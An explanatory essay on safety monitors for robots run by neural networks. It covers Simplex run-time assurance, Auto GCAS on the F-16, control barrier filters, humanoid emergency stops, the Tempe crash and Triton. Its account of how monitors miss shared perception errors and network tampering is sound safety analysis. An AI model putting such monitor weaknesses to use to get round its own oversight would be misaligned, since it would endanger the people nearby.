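American law puts the main duty on the employer who uses the robot, not on its manufacturer. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, has no regulation specific to robots, so it applies general rules on guarding machines and isolating their power during maintenance. It can also use a clause in the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 that requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm.

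Voluntary standards help OSHA show that an industry recognises a hazard and has a practical way to reduce it. For industrial robots, the main one is R15.06. The Association for Advancing Automation, a trade body, published a new edition on 29 October 2025, replacing the 2012 edition. According to ANSI, the first two parts match ISO 10218:2025, and a third covers the factories that use robots. The first two parts grew from 162 to 374 pages and now treat a space as safeguarded if sensors and scanners protect it, even without a fence.

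An employer that ignores R15.06 does not automatically break the law, but will find it harder to defend itself after an accident. Robot makers also have a reason to follow the standard, because injured workers can sue them. But no federal rule requires an outside body to assess an industrial robot's safety functions before sale, even if they use machine learning. A company that also sells the robot in Europe may have it assessed for that market anyway, but one that sells only in the United States can rely on its own judgement.

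## Putting a simple safety monitor over a learned controller, 1998 to 2026

An engineer can read a conventional robot's task program line by line. A growing number of robots are instead controlled by a neural network, a large set of numbers that training adjusts until the network's outputs match a collection of examples. A vision-language-action model, for instance, takes camera images and an instruction in words, such as "put the cup in the sink", and outputs the robot's next movements.

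Much of the evidence that railway, nuclear and aviation assessors rely on does not exist for a learned controller. Assessors trace requirements through railway software, but they cannot easily do this for a model whose rules nobody wrote down. They also review code, but the code that runs a neural network is mostly multiplication, and they can learn little from it about what the network will do. They list the ways a part can fail, as railway engineers did for relays, but a network can handle one image correctly and fail on another that looks the same to a person. Researchers have proved some safety properties of neural networks, but Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, consider many of these systems too complex for rigorous guarantees.

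Testing can replace only part of this evidence. Supporting a rate of one dangerous movement per million hours requires 4.6 million hours of operation without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 robots could complete those hours in about six months, but the result would apply only to that version of the model, in places like those where the robots worked.

Engineers can instead leave the network untrusted and limit what it can do. In run-time assurance, a trusted monitor checks a complex controller during operation and switches to a simpler, safe one when a limit is near.

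### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind predates today's learned robots. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presents a method meant to let engineers install new control software while a plant is running. They demonstrated it on a machine that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing.

Lui Sha, one of the designers, explains the principle with a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove that a fast one is. They can still use the fast one, because checking that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it. A small, proven program stops the fast one from adding, changing or deleting items, and then checks the order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead.

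A robot's commands are harder to check, because there is often no correct answer to compare them with. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, therefore tests only whether the machine would still be within the backup's control after carrying out the command. A clumsy or pointless command can pass. The process repeats many times a second:

1. The complex controller, which may be a neural network or a person, proposes a command.
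2. The monitor predicts the machine's position and speed after that command.
3. If the backup controller could still keep the machine safe from there, a switch lets the command through.
4. If not, the switch gives control to the backup.

The recoverable set consists of the states from which the backup can keep the machine safe. Sha cites the Boeing 777 as an example. He writes that its normal control software should keep the aircraft within limits that simpler control laws developed for the 747 can handle.

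In the original design, engineers must verify the monitor, the switch and the backup. A later variant does not need a trusted backup. As Hobbs and colleagues explain, the monitor checks each plan the backup proposes, and if the backup fails to find a new safe plan, the machine follows the last plan that passed. The backup can therefore be a neural network, but the monitor's predictions must be correct.

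### Why the monitor must act early

A crash can become unavoidable before a machine hits anything. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. No brakes can stop the car in time, so it has already left the recoverable set.

For a vehicle that can brake at a steady rate a and is a distance d from an obstacle, the highest recoverable speed is

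v = √(2 × a × d)

Suppose a vehicle is 10.5 metres from a wall, moving towards it at 10 metres per second, and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 10 metres to stop, so it has half a metre to spare. Its learned controller commands an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and the monitor checks ten times a second. By the next check, the vehicle would be 9.49 metres from the wall and need 10.40 metres to stop. A monitor that predicts this will brake immediately and stop the vehicle in time, whereas one that waits until the vehicle has left the recoverable set will brake a tenth of a second later, and the vehicle will hit the wall at 3 metres per second.

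Real systems need a larger margin, because sensors are inaccurate, brakes take time to respond and floors can be slippery. A larger margin also makes the monitor interrupt more often when nothing is wrong.

Engineers can calculate the recoverable set in advance for a simple machine. For a complex one, they usually have the monitor simulate the backup manoeuvre repeatedly during operation. The simulated manoeuvre must end in a condition the machine can maintain, such as standing still for a ground vehicle or circling at a safe height for an aircraft. Run-time assurance can therefore protect a machine that cannot safely be switched off, provided its designers can find such a condition.

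Designers also have to decide when to return control to the complex controller. If the switch does this as soon as the machine is inside the recoverable set, control may pass back and forth rapidly and wear out the motors. In many designs, the switch therefore waits until the backup has cleared the danger or a person has approved the return.

### An F-16 with an unconscious pilot

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 fighter at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, radioed him three times to recover. At the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

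In Auto GCAS, the pilot is the complex controller. The system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began to recover now, and compares it with a stored terrain map. According to Edwards Air Force Base, whose test squadron flew the trials, the recovery begins when the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The F-16 version has only one manoeuvre, a roll to upright and a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. A single manoeuvre is easy to verify in advance, and this one matches how pilots are trained to recover.

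The designers ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" last. This order reflects how pilots would react to false alarms. One told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off, which they can do. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and pulled up when they felt they had to. From the results, engineers decided that an automatic recovery does not count as a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still clear the ground. At 400 knots, an F-16 covers about 310 metres in that time.

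Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 test flights without a failure. If those tests resembled real emergencies, we can be 99 per cent confident that the system fails in fewer than about one in 360 pull-ups. Hobbs and colleagues give the system's reliability as 98 per cent. At that rate, about 33 of the 1,670 pull-ups would have failed, so the two figures probably measure different things.

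The system had saved four pilots by May 2016. By May 2020 it had saved 10 pilots and 9 aircraft, according to a Lockheed Martin count reproduced by Defence Blog. That already matched the 10 lives the Air Force had expected it to save over the F-16's remaining service life. Popular Science reports that it saved another unconscious pilot in July 2020. These counts are strong evidence that the system works, but they do not include crashes it failed to prevent or unnecessary pull-ups in service.

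The system stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, and when equipment it depends on has failed. Each exclusion prevents a harmful pull-up but also reduces protection.

Other air forces are still adding automatic ground collision avoidance. Taiwan's defence ministry asked the US Air Force to speed up its version after an F-16 crashed into the sea in January 2026, and tests of new flight software followed in July, according to Liberty Times' *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported on 2 December 2026 that Israel had ordered a system for its F-16s that takes over even if the pilot is unconscious. Stassis (2026) reports in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* that the US Air Force has begun testing F-16s modified so that AI agents can fly them.

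### A standard for untrusted functions

In 2017, the standards body ASTM International turned this approach into a standard for drones, F3269. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), may also apply to crewed aircraft, and its first worked example is a ground collision avoidance system. The standard calls for a monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions, plus an input manager that checks data before the trusted parts use it.

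Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues helped to write the current edition of the standard, and their paper *ASTM F3269* describes its two main rules from a late draft. One concerns development assurance. If an error in the learned function could be catastrophic, that function would normally need level A, but under this rule the monitor, switch and recovery function must meet level A instead. The strict work then applies to smaller programs that people can analyse.

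The other rule requires a monitor that can detect the complex function's misbehaviour, and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe, in every condition where the complex function operates. If a drone's recovery function works only in winds up to 30 knots, the manufacturer must develop a better one or prohibit flights in stronger winds, however well the neural network copes with them.

One example in the standard is an autopilot that keeps learning in flight. If it attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, the recovery function takes over, and the pilot can disconnect both. Manufacturers can also update the learned function after certification without repeating most of the approval work. This would be very useful for neural networks, which developers retrain often.

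The standard is voluntary, and ASTM writes only that it expects the practice to help complex functions gain acceptance. Hobbs and colleagues warn that run-time assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

### Errors that the monitor shares

Suppose a robot's learned controller issues an unsafe command once per 100 hours, and the monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of them. If the backup always works, unsafe commands get through at a rate of

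0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵ per hour

or about once in 11 years of continuous running.

Now suppose that 5 per cent of the unsafe commands come from a perception error that the monitor shares. For example, the controller and monitor may use the same camera software, which fails to detect a person in a dark coat. The controller steers towards the person, and the monitor correctly calculates that no detected object is in the path. All of these commands get through, at a rate of 0.01 × 0.05, or 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is once in 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks.

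The table adds the two contributions, in unsafe commands per hour.

| Share the monitor misses through its own errors | No shared errors | 0.1 per cent shared | 5 per cent shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| None | 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

With 5 per cent of errors shared, even perfect logic reduces the rate by only about 2 per cent. The shared errors have the same effect as the beta factor for two boiler trips. Making the monitor simple enough to be possibly perfect, in Littlewood and Rushby's sense, does not help when its input is wrong.

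As a rough comparison, performance level d allows fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. Matching that rate in this example would mean that no more than 1 unsafe command in 10,000 got through for any reason. A better controller would also help, because every figure in the table is proportional to how often the controller issues unsafe commands. If an update made unsafe commands ten times as frequent, the same monitor would let through ten times as many.

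A separate sensor would reduce the risk much more than better logic would. If a laser scanner stopped the robot in 99 of every 100 cases that the camera software got wrong, the shared contribution would fall from 5 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The F-16's Auto GCAS already has this kind of independence. It uses satellite positioning and a stored map, so a pilot's confusion or loss of consciousness does not affect its information about the ground. A robot in a busy kitchen has no stored map of where people will be, so its monitor has to detect them as they move.

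ASTM's input manager reduces the problem but cannot remove it. It can reject a reading that is impossible or conflicts with another sensor, but if two cameras both miss the dark coat, their readings agree and pass the check.

### Guidance on AI and functional safety

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC published a technical report on this subject, TR 5469, in January 2024. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers three uses of AI:

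- AI inside a safety function
- conventional safety functions that protect people from equipment controlled by AI
- AI as a tool for designing and developing safety functions

It therefore accepts the use of a conventional monitor to supervise a learned controller as one option, but does not rule out a learned monitor. A technical report gives information rather than requirements, so manufacturers cannot comply with it as they would with a standard.

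Its planned successor, TS 22440, will go further by including requirements. These will be in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, and two more parts will give guidance and examples. The series covers the same three uses, includes details on machine learning and, according to ISO/IEC, considers how security threats can affect safety. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains the examples, was still some way from publication in spring 2026. ISO/IEC lists voting on its committee draft as having closed on 11 April.

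Suppliers already cite both documents. Synapticon's *POSITRON Whitepaper*, which describes a safety system for humanoid robots, calls its architecture compliant with TR 5469 and TS 22440. That means little, because TR 5469 has no requirements and TS 22440 was unfinished. The design is more promising, because it separates a predictable safety loop from the AI control. It also keeps the robot upright in an emergency, since cutting the power would make it fall. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

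European aviation guidance puts more weight on evidence about the network itself. The second issue of EASA's non-binding concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, proposes "learning assurance". Developers plan and check how they select data and train the model, much as development assurance requires for ordinary software. The paper covers AI that assists people or works with them. If developers cannot explain a network's behaviour well enough, they may supervise it by other means. In November 2025 EASA began consulting on its first formal proposal for trustworthy AI in aviation.

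Europe already adjusts its requirements for some drones to the risk of each operation, and run-time assurance can help limit that risk. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German cargo drone that flies over unpopulated areas. If it leaves its permitted area, a monitor ends the flight before the drone can reach a populated one. The monitor needs only the drone's position, so it can work without the main controller's perception.

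### Safety filters on robots

Much recent work on robots uses a safety filter, which changes an unsafe command as little as possible instead of handing control to a backup. The designer chooses a quantity h that is positive while the robot is safe, such as its distance from an obstacle. The filter then requires

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a constant. The closer the robot gets to the obstacle, the more slowly it may approach. Engineers call h a control barrier function. Among all the commands that meet the condition, the filter selects the one nearest to the model's.

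For example, if α is 2 per second, a robot hand 20 centimetres from an obstacle may approach it at up to 40 centimetres per second. At 5 centimetres, the limit is 10 centimetres per second. If the model commands an approach speed of 30 at that distance, the filter reduces it to 10 and leaves any sideways movement unchanged.

*Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes a filter of this kind for vision-language-action models. The filter uses the distance between a simplified shape of the robot and the perceived obstacle. An elbow can hit someone while the hand is clear, so *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) and *VLPSA* (2026) extend filtering to the rest of the robot. All such filters depend on detecting the obstacle. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) proposes a filter guided by the model's own attention, the internal weights that set how much each part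 of the input counts. This makes good use of what the model has learned, but if the model overlooks a person, the filter may miss that person too.

Distance is easy to calculate, but hazards such as spilling are hard to put into a formula. For these, researchers train the filter as well as the controller. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) reports a hardware experiment in which a robot arm handled a bag that would spill if lifted. Without a filter, the robot spilled it every time. A filter that switched to a safe action, as in Simplex, kept the bag lowest but allowed very little movement along the table. The paper proposes a gradual filter intended to avoid such abrupt restrictions.

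The same work shows that the need for fast computation restricts the design. A filter that used a vision model with 19 million parameters to predict the result of each possible command could not evaluate 50 commands at once on a graphics processor with 48 gigabytes of memory. A filter that scored commands directly could evaluate thousands in 10 milliseconds. But the faster filter relies on a learned estimate of danger, so it lacks the evidence that made a simple monitor attractive.

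*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tested a learned filter that accepts a rule stated in words. When a robot stacked blocks, the filter usually guided the arm to the correct block, but the robot completed the stack much less often because many failures came later. In other tests, the filter distinguished an object the robot had to avoid from one it could touch. Stating rules in words is useful for a household robot, whose owner cannot write a barrier function, but a filter that follows a rule most of the time is not a safety function in the industrial sense.

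Filtering can also make the model less reliable. *Intervention-Robust VLA* explains that a correction can put the robot in a situation unlike the demonstrations used to train the model, where the model is more likely to make mistakes. A model may therefore issue unsafe commands more often with a filter than developers measured without one, in which case every figure in the table above would rise in proportion. The paper proposes training on more varied demonstrations.

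## Which requirements carry over to autonomous robots and which do not

Railways, nuclear power and aviation all try to prevent a single cause from disabling both a machine and its safeguards, but they separate different things and rely on different safe states.

| Industry | What it separates | Against which causes | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | Items whose joint failure would be dangerous, such as two computers that must agree before a signal clears | Short circuits, shared power supplies, heat, wrong data | Trains at rest |
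| Nuclear power | Protection from control, and redundant protection channels from each other | Fire, flood, electrical faults, shared software mistakes | Control rods in and the core still cooled |
| Civil aviation | Redundant equipment for the same function, and programs that share a computer | Engine bursts, fire, loss of power, development mistakes | None in flight, so the aircraft must keep flying until it lands |

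Whether stopping makes a robot safe depends on the robot. An arm bolted to the floor can stop safely, as a train can. A robot carrying boiling oil still has a hazard to manage after it stops, as a reactor does, and a two-legged robot has to keep controlling its movement to avoid falling, as an aircraft does.

### A separate way to stop

Aviation, nuclear power and rail all have equipment that works when the normal controls fail. For robot arms and wheeled robots, an emergency stop that bypasses the task program already does this job. The designer still has to account for the load, because a gripper that opens when it loses power will drop whatever it is holding.

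Stopping partway through a task can also be dangerous. If a robot freezes while pouring hot water, the water keeps pouring. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) recommends withdrawing a robot's permission to act at random points in a task and checking that it finishes or backs out as its owners intended.

A more basic problem is that a walking robot falls over when the power goes off. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, put the average humanoid at 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms. At 0.5 metres per second, such a robot has about 8 joules of kinetic energy. If it topples and its centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, it releases about 520 joules, more than 60 times as much. Locking the joints does not help, because a robot locked in mid-stride is usually off balance.

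In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens tried to find out exactly where the older method fails. They built a conventional safety system around a small humanoid, a Unitree G1, that moved cubes in a cell 3 metres by 1.5. If someone crossed a light curtain or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent the robot a stop command by radio. In an ordinary machine, a pair of power switches carries out the final step of the stop, and in a Siemens reference design the pair fails dangerously about once in 79,000 years of continuous running. The humanoid relies for that step on the software that keeps it upright, for which nobody has established a failure rate.

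The engineers cut the robot's communications in four ways, three times each, and every time it came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds. But twelve successes are only enough to show, with 99 per cent confidence, that the method fails in less than about a third of attempts. Ding and colleagues do not claim certification for the complete system.

The robot also takes longer to stop than a machine that can brake. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot has to finish its step, and if it stops too abruptly it may fall. The worst-case response time was about 1.1 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.76 metres in that time, which is more than the width of the cell, even without counting the robot's own movement.

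One remedy is to predict when a stop would fail. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict whether a G1 humanoid could reach a stable standing pose from its current position without falling or hitting anything. They replayed recorded positions in a simulator to find out which stops would succeed. The robot should stop before it reaches a position from which it can't stop safely, much as run-time assurance switches to a backup while the backup can still keep the system safe. On five new runs of the real robot, the network correctly classified 94.1 per cent of the unsafe positions but only 70.0 per cent of the safe ones, so it would often interrupt the work unnecessarily.

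With a stricter setting, the network recognised 99.4 per cent of unsafe positions in simulation and accepted 62 per cent of safe ones. A miss rate below 1 per cent falls in the SIL 2 range only for a function that acts less than about once a year. A robot's stop acts much more often, so Sun and colleagues are too generous when they argue that accuracy above 99 per cent satisfies SIL 2. If the robot came close to an unsafe position once every 100 hours and the network missed 0.6 per cent of them, the rate would be 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, 60 times the SIL 2 limit. A SIL also covers how the makers developed the function. The network also recognised fewer unsafe positions when floor friction was higher, 74.7 per cent compared with 88.8 per cent under normal simulated conditions.

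A walking robot therefore needs something closer to aviation's rule that no single failure be catastrophic. This is hard for a biped to meet, because an airliner has several control surfaces that can substitute for one another, while a biped with a failed knee motor may be unable to stay up. Unlike an aircraft, though, a biped can often crouch or lie down within seconds and then switch off safely, so its balance system has to keep working after a fault for seconds rather than hours. Makers can also limit the harm of a fall by making the robot lighter or keeping people out of falling range. Where the job allows it, they can put the upper body on a wheeled base that stays upright without power, so that the ordinary stop works again.

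### The standard for balancing robots

Most robot safety standards assume a fixed or naturally stable base. Prather and Keller found only one that does not exclude robots that balance, the American R15.08-1, and its stability tests cover only tipping caused by a load that is too heavy or too far out.

ISO 25785-1, *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill this gap. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". Its starting point is therefore that cutting the power may create a hazard. The standard applies to robots with any number of legs or wheels, but only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It does not cover homes or loads such as molten metal and acids. A second part will cover installing the robots for particular jobs.

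ISO 25785-1 was a working draft in June 2025 and had reached consultation on a committee draft by June 2026. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a component maker that sits on the working group, gives a three-year timeline from July 2025, which points to publication in mid-2028. Work on a European version, prEN ISO 25785-1, began on 9 January 2026, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*. Meanwhile, Counterpoint Research projects that companies will ship more than 50,000 humanoids in 2026, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026).

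Novanta writes that the group wants to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. That suits a young technology, but an outcome is useful as a requirement only if someone can test it, and Prather and Keller found no published test method for balance. They also doubt that failures per hour are the right measure, because a robot can fall on a wet floor with every part working correctly. They suggest borrowing a method from self-driving cars, where engineers analyse what a system cannot handle as well as how its parts can fail.

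### Separate sensing and the death in Tempe

A monitor needs its own way to sense the robot's surroundings. A fatal crash in Arizona shows how a company can end up without an independent detector for reasons that seem sensible at the time.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system, and that system was in control. The road was dry and had street lighting.

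The investigators found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path (Bus & Motorcoach News). A newsletter article, *Blind Spot*, explains that the system kept reclassifying her and that each change reset the tracking, so it did not detect that she was moving into the car's path. The system recognised an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 40 mph. Uber had disabled emergency braking in its own software because it behaved erratically, so the car slowed only gently. The system alerted the operator about 0.2 seconds before impact.

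Even that late, hard braking would have reduced the impact speed. The car was travelling at 40 mph and was about 21 metres from her. Braking immediately at 7 metres per second squared would have slowed it to about 10 mph by the time it hit her, or about 22 mph if the brakes had taken 0.3 seconds to engage.

The car also came with Volvo's automatic emergency braking, a second detector that Uber's programmers had not designed. Uber switched the braking system off when its own computer was driving. According to Streetsblog USA, Uber explained that Volvo had designed the car for a human driver and that Uber could not at the time build its own system on top of Volvo's.

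This left the operator as the only independent safeguard, and she was looking at her phone. Less than five months earlier, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one (Fortune, 2019). The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and also found that the Uber unit running the tests had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety staff.

Uber removed two automatic safeguards and one human one without replacing them. Its concern about automatic braking was reasonable, because two systems that can both apply the brakes may interfere with each other, and a car that brakes hard for no reason on a 45 mph road may cause a crash behind it. But Uber could have driven more slowly, or kept the second operator, until it had an emergency brake it trusted. Better perception would also have worked. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four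 seconds before impact.

Separate sensing should be easier for robots than for cars, because robots move slowly. At 40 mph a car needs about 23 metres to stop. On a city street it cannot brake for every object within that distance, so it has to work out what each object is and where it is going. A factory truck can stop in under 2 metres, so its laser scanner can stop it for anything in the way.

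A scanner that stops a robot whenever an object is nearby doesn't work for a robot that has to touch things. Melonee Wise of the robot maker Agility Robotics made this point at a trade show in 2025 (Tech Briefs, 2025). Wheeled warehouse robots stay safe by keeping away from everything, but a humanoid is only worth buying if it can pick things up, and the scanner would stop it in front of every box. Designers can let the hands reach objects without triggering a stop and limit their force, but then the scanner no longer protects a person whose hand is on the same box. Wise said there were "zero" humanoids that could safely share a space with people, even without handling the same object.

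Fitting another sensor is also not enough to make the sensing independent. The Siemens robot's own laser scanner stopped it for obstacles, but Ding and colleagues left the scanner out of their safety case because they had not established its independence or reliability.

### Harms that a simple monitor misses

Littlewood and Rushby's argument for a simple second channel assumes that the danger can be detected with a simple rule. In a reactor, pressure above the limit is dangerous whatever the operators intend. Much of the harm a household robot could do depends on what people intend, so it can't be detected with a simple rule.

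A monitor that checks only speed, distance and force would let a robot burn a child with a hot pan. Suppose the robot takes the pan off the hob and holds it out to the child. Its hand moves at 0.2 metres per second, presses with a few newtons and stops at an acceptable distance. The force is below every limit in ISO/TS 15066. The speed is well below the maximum of 0.5 metres per second near people suggested by China's first national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027 (Beijing Daily, 2026, *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”*).

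One response is to have the monitor check only physical limits anyway. If it also has to judge whether a pan is hot, whether the person is a child and whether the child is about to grab the pan, it needs a large learned model. Nobody can check such a model thoroughly, and it would tend to make the same mistakes as the controller it supervises. Sharif (2026), in *Rethinking robotic safety*, argues for this division of labour, with AI doing the perception and a predictable safety core underneath that still works when the AI is wrong.

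This is a good reason to keep the physical monitor simple, but the monitor will still miss some harms, such as those from a hot pan. Something else has to deal with those, and there are several candidates.

Some of these harms can be prevented with physical limits if the robot has the right sensor. The Italian humanoid Gene.01 has a skin that detects temperature, according to Robotics & Automation News. A robot like that could follow a rule against bringing anything above 50°C within a metre of a person. The rule is easy to check, but it would also stop the robot from serving hot soup. And no cheap sensor can detect that a pill is the wrong one, or that opening a door would let a toddler out onto a busy road.

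Restricting the robot's tasks is more reliable. In a factory, someone has to assess each task before the robot starts work, so they have already considered whether the workpiece is hot. ISO 25785-1 goes further and excludes dangerous loads and homes from its scope. A household robot could likewise have a short list of things it may hand to people. Its owner would probably find this annoying, since the main attraction of a general-purpose robot is that nobody has to list its tasks in advance.

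The remaining option is a second learned model that checks the action. Suppose, for illustration, that a robot hands someone an object 50 times a day, that 1 handover in 10,000 would be harmful, and that the second model catches 95 per cent of those. Each robot then makes a harmful handover about once in 11 years instead of nearly twice a year. A fleet of 50,000 such robots would still make about 4,600 harmful handovers a year, and the 95 per cent holds only if the second model does not make the same mistakes as the first. The second model is therefore useful as an extra layer, but not as a safety function in the sense of SIL 2 or performance level d.

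Some possible harms involve no dangerous movement. In a draft ethics standard for humanoids, a Chinese ministry warns of distorted emotional bonds between people and robots and calls for a one-click switch to turn off the robot's emotional behaviour (Stan (2026), in *Humanoid robot ethics standard*). But most of the studies Sárosi reviewed deal with physical safety, and fewer with cybersecurity, standards or social effects.

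### Separate hardware on a shared network

Distance, insulation and separate processors give little protection against an attacker who can reach both systems over a network. According to the FBI, malware called Triton reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East in June 2017 and again in August. These controllers were there to shut the plant down in an emergency. The US government has attributed the malware to a research institute controlled by the Russian government.

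The safety controllers were separate equipment from the plant's ordinary controls, as process safety engineers recommend, but the attackers could reach them through the plant's networks. Two systems can therefore pass every test for fire, flood and electrical faults and still have a common cause of failure. Engineers cannot estimate how likely this is from reliability data, because an attacker chooses when to act and can try to disable the protection just before causing the danger.

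Robots are more exposed to remote tampering than most nuclear plants because they usually have a wireless connection and their makers send them software updates, often to thousands of machines at once. If the learned controller and the safety monitor share an update server and passwords, one break-in can change both. A robot maker could adopt the physical lock that nuclear guidance calls for on safety software, so that someone has to be at the robot to update its monitor.

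The argument against isolating the monitor is that it makes repairs hard. If the maker finds a dangerous fault in 10,000 household robots, a remote update can fix them overnight, while visiting each one could take months. This is another reason to keep the monitor small, because a small program seldom needs changing and so can go without remote updates.

Diversity also makes an attack harder. Triton's makers designed it for one model of controller running particular versions of its built-in software, so it would not have worked on a different model. But if every robot in a fleet has the same monitor, an attacker has thousands of identical targets.

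A plant whose safety system detects tampering can usually reach a safe state by shutting down, although this is expensive. A walking robot that detects tampering still needs working software to stay upright. Its emergency stop may also depend on radio, as in the Siemens cell, where numbered messages, checksums and a time limit protect the link. These measures catch messages that interference has damaged or delayed, but they do not prove who sent a message.

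### Who pays and who approves

An unnecessary reactor trip costs the owner money, and an unnecessary red signal delays passengers, but neither usually hurts anyone. Both industries can therefore accept protection that errs on the side of caution. A robot that stops for no reason can block a corridor, leave a task unfinished or, if it walks on two legs, fall. Its owner may also switch the protection off, as the F-16 pilots said they would and as Uber did with its emergency braking.

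The weight of a second computer and another set of sensors matters much more in a robot than in a power station, because a heavier robot falls harder. The extra hardware also uses battery power. Price is a problem mainly for small manufacturers. If a certified safety controller cost a hypothetical $5 million to develop, it would add $500 to each robot for a company that sells 10,000 and $50,000 for one that sells 100. Manufacturers could share the cost by buying the same components from specialist suppliers, but any hidden mistake in a component would then be in every robot that uses it.

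Robot makers mostly assess their own products, unlike makers in the three older industries, although Europe's Machinery Regulation will make an exception for safety components with self-evolving behaviour. The Tempe crash shows the risk of self-assessment, because Uber's test unit had nobody whose main job was to object. In December 2019 the NTSB asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, to require companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment, which was voluntary at the time. NHTSA (2020) replied the following March.

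Approval in advance does not guarantee safety either, as the 737 MAX showed, and it would be hard to apply to a learned controller that changes every month. A reasonable compromise is to have an outside body approve the monitor, the stop and the limits once, and let the maker update the rest. This works only for harms that the monitor covers. In the hot pan case, the learned model is the only safeguard, so someone should check its updates too.

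Most of the people writing the new standard, ISO 25785-1, work for companies that will have to follow it. Tech Briefs lists three leaders of the American delegation, one each from Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics and a trade association. They know more than almost anyone else about robots that balance, and industry engineers also helped write the railway and nuclear standards. But railway and nuclear regulators could add requirements that the companies did not want, and American robot makers face no regulator with a comparable role.

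### Cheaper sensors in place of certified parts

Sharif, a founder of the robot safety company 3Laws, thinks robot makers often don't need certified safety sensors, which are expensive. He would use several types of cheaper sensors and validate them together as one safety function. His company gives him a commercial interest in the question, but the idea is consistent with what the older industries learned about diversity. For example, a camera may miss a dark coat that an ultrasonic sensor detects.

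The objection to using several cheap sensors instead of a certified scanner is that people will multiply the sensors' failure rates as if the failures were independent. Suppose each of three sensors misses 1 person in 100. If they fail independently, all three miss the same person once in a million times. If 5 per cent of the misses have a cause that affects all three, such as thick steam or a badly placed shelf, all three miss the person about once in 2,000 times, or 500 times as often. A certified scanner also comes with evidence about how it fails and how quickly it detects its own faults. Cheap sensors usually lack this evidence, and their suppliers may change the design without telling anyone, which makes earlier tests less relevant.

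Validating the array as a whole, as Sharif proposes, partly addresses this because the test does not assume independence. It is also practical, because a claim of fewer than 1 miss in 1,000 requires 4,600 trials, and a maker can easily have people walk in front of a robot that many times. The trials must include the steam, the dark coats and the children, and the maker must repeat them when a sensor changes.

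The two sides are closer than they sound. ISO 13849-1, which Sharif cites in support, already gives credit for diversity and does not require every part to have its own certificate. But a maker who uses ordinary parts has to produce the evidence on failure rates, fault detection and common-cause failures that would have come with a certified part, however many sensors the robot has. For a company that sells many thousands of robots, producing this evidence may well be cheaper than buying certified sensors for each one.
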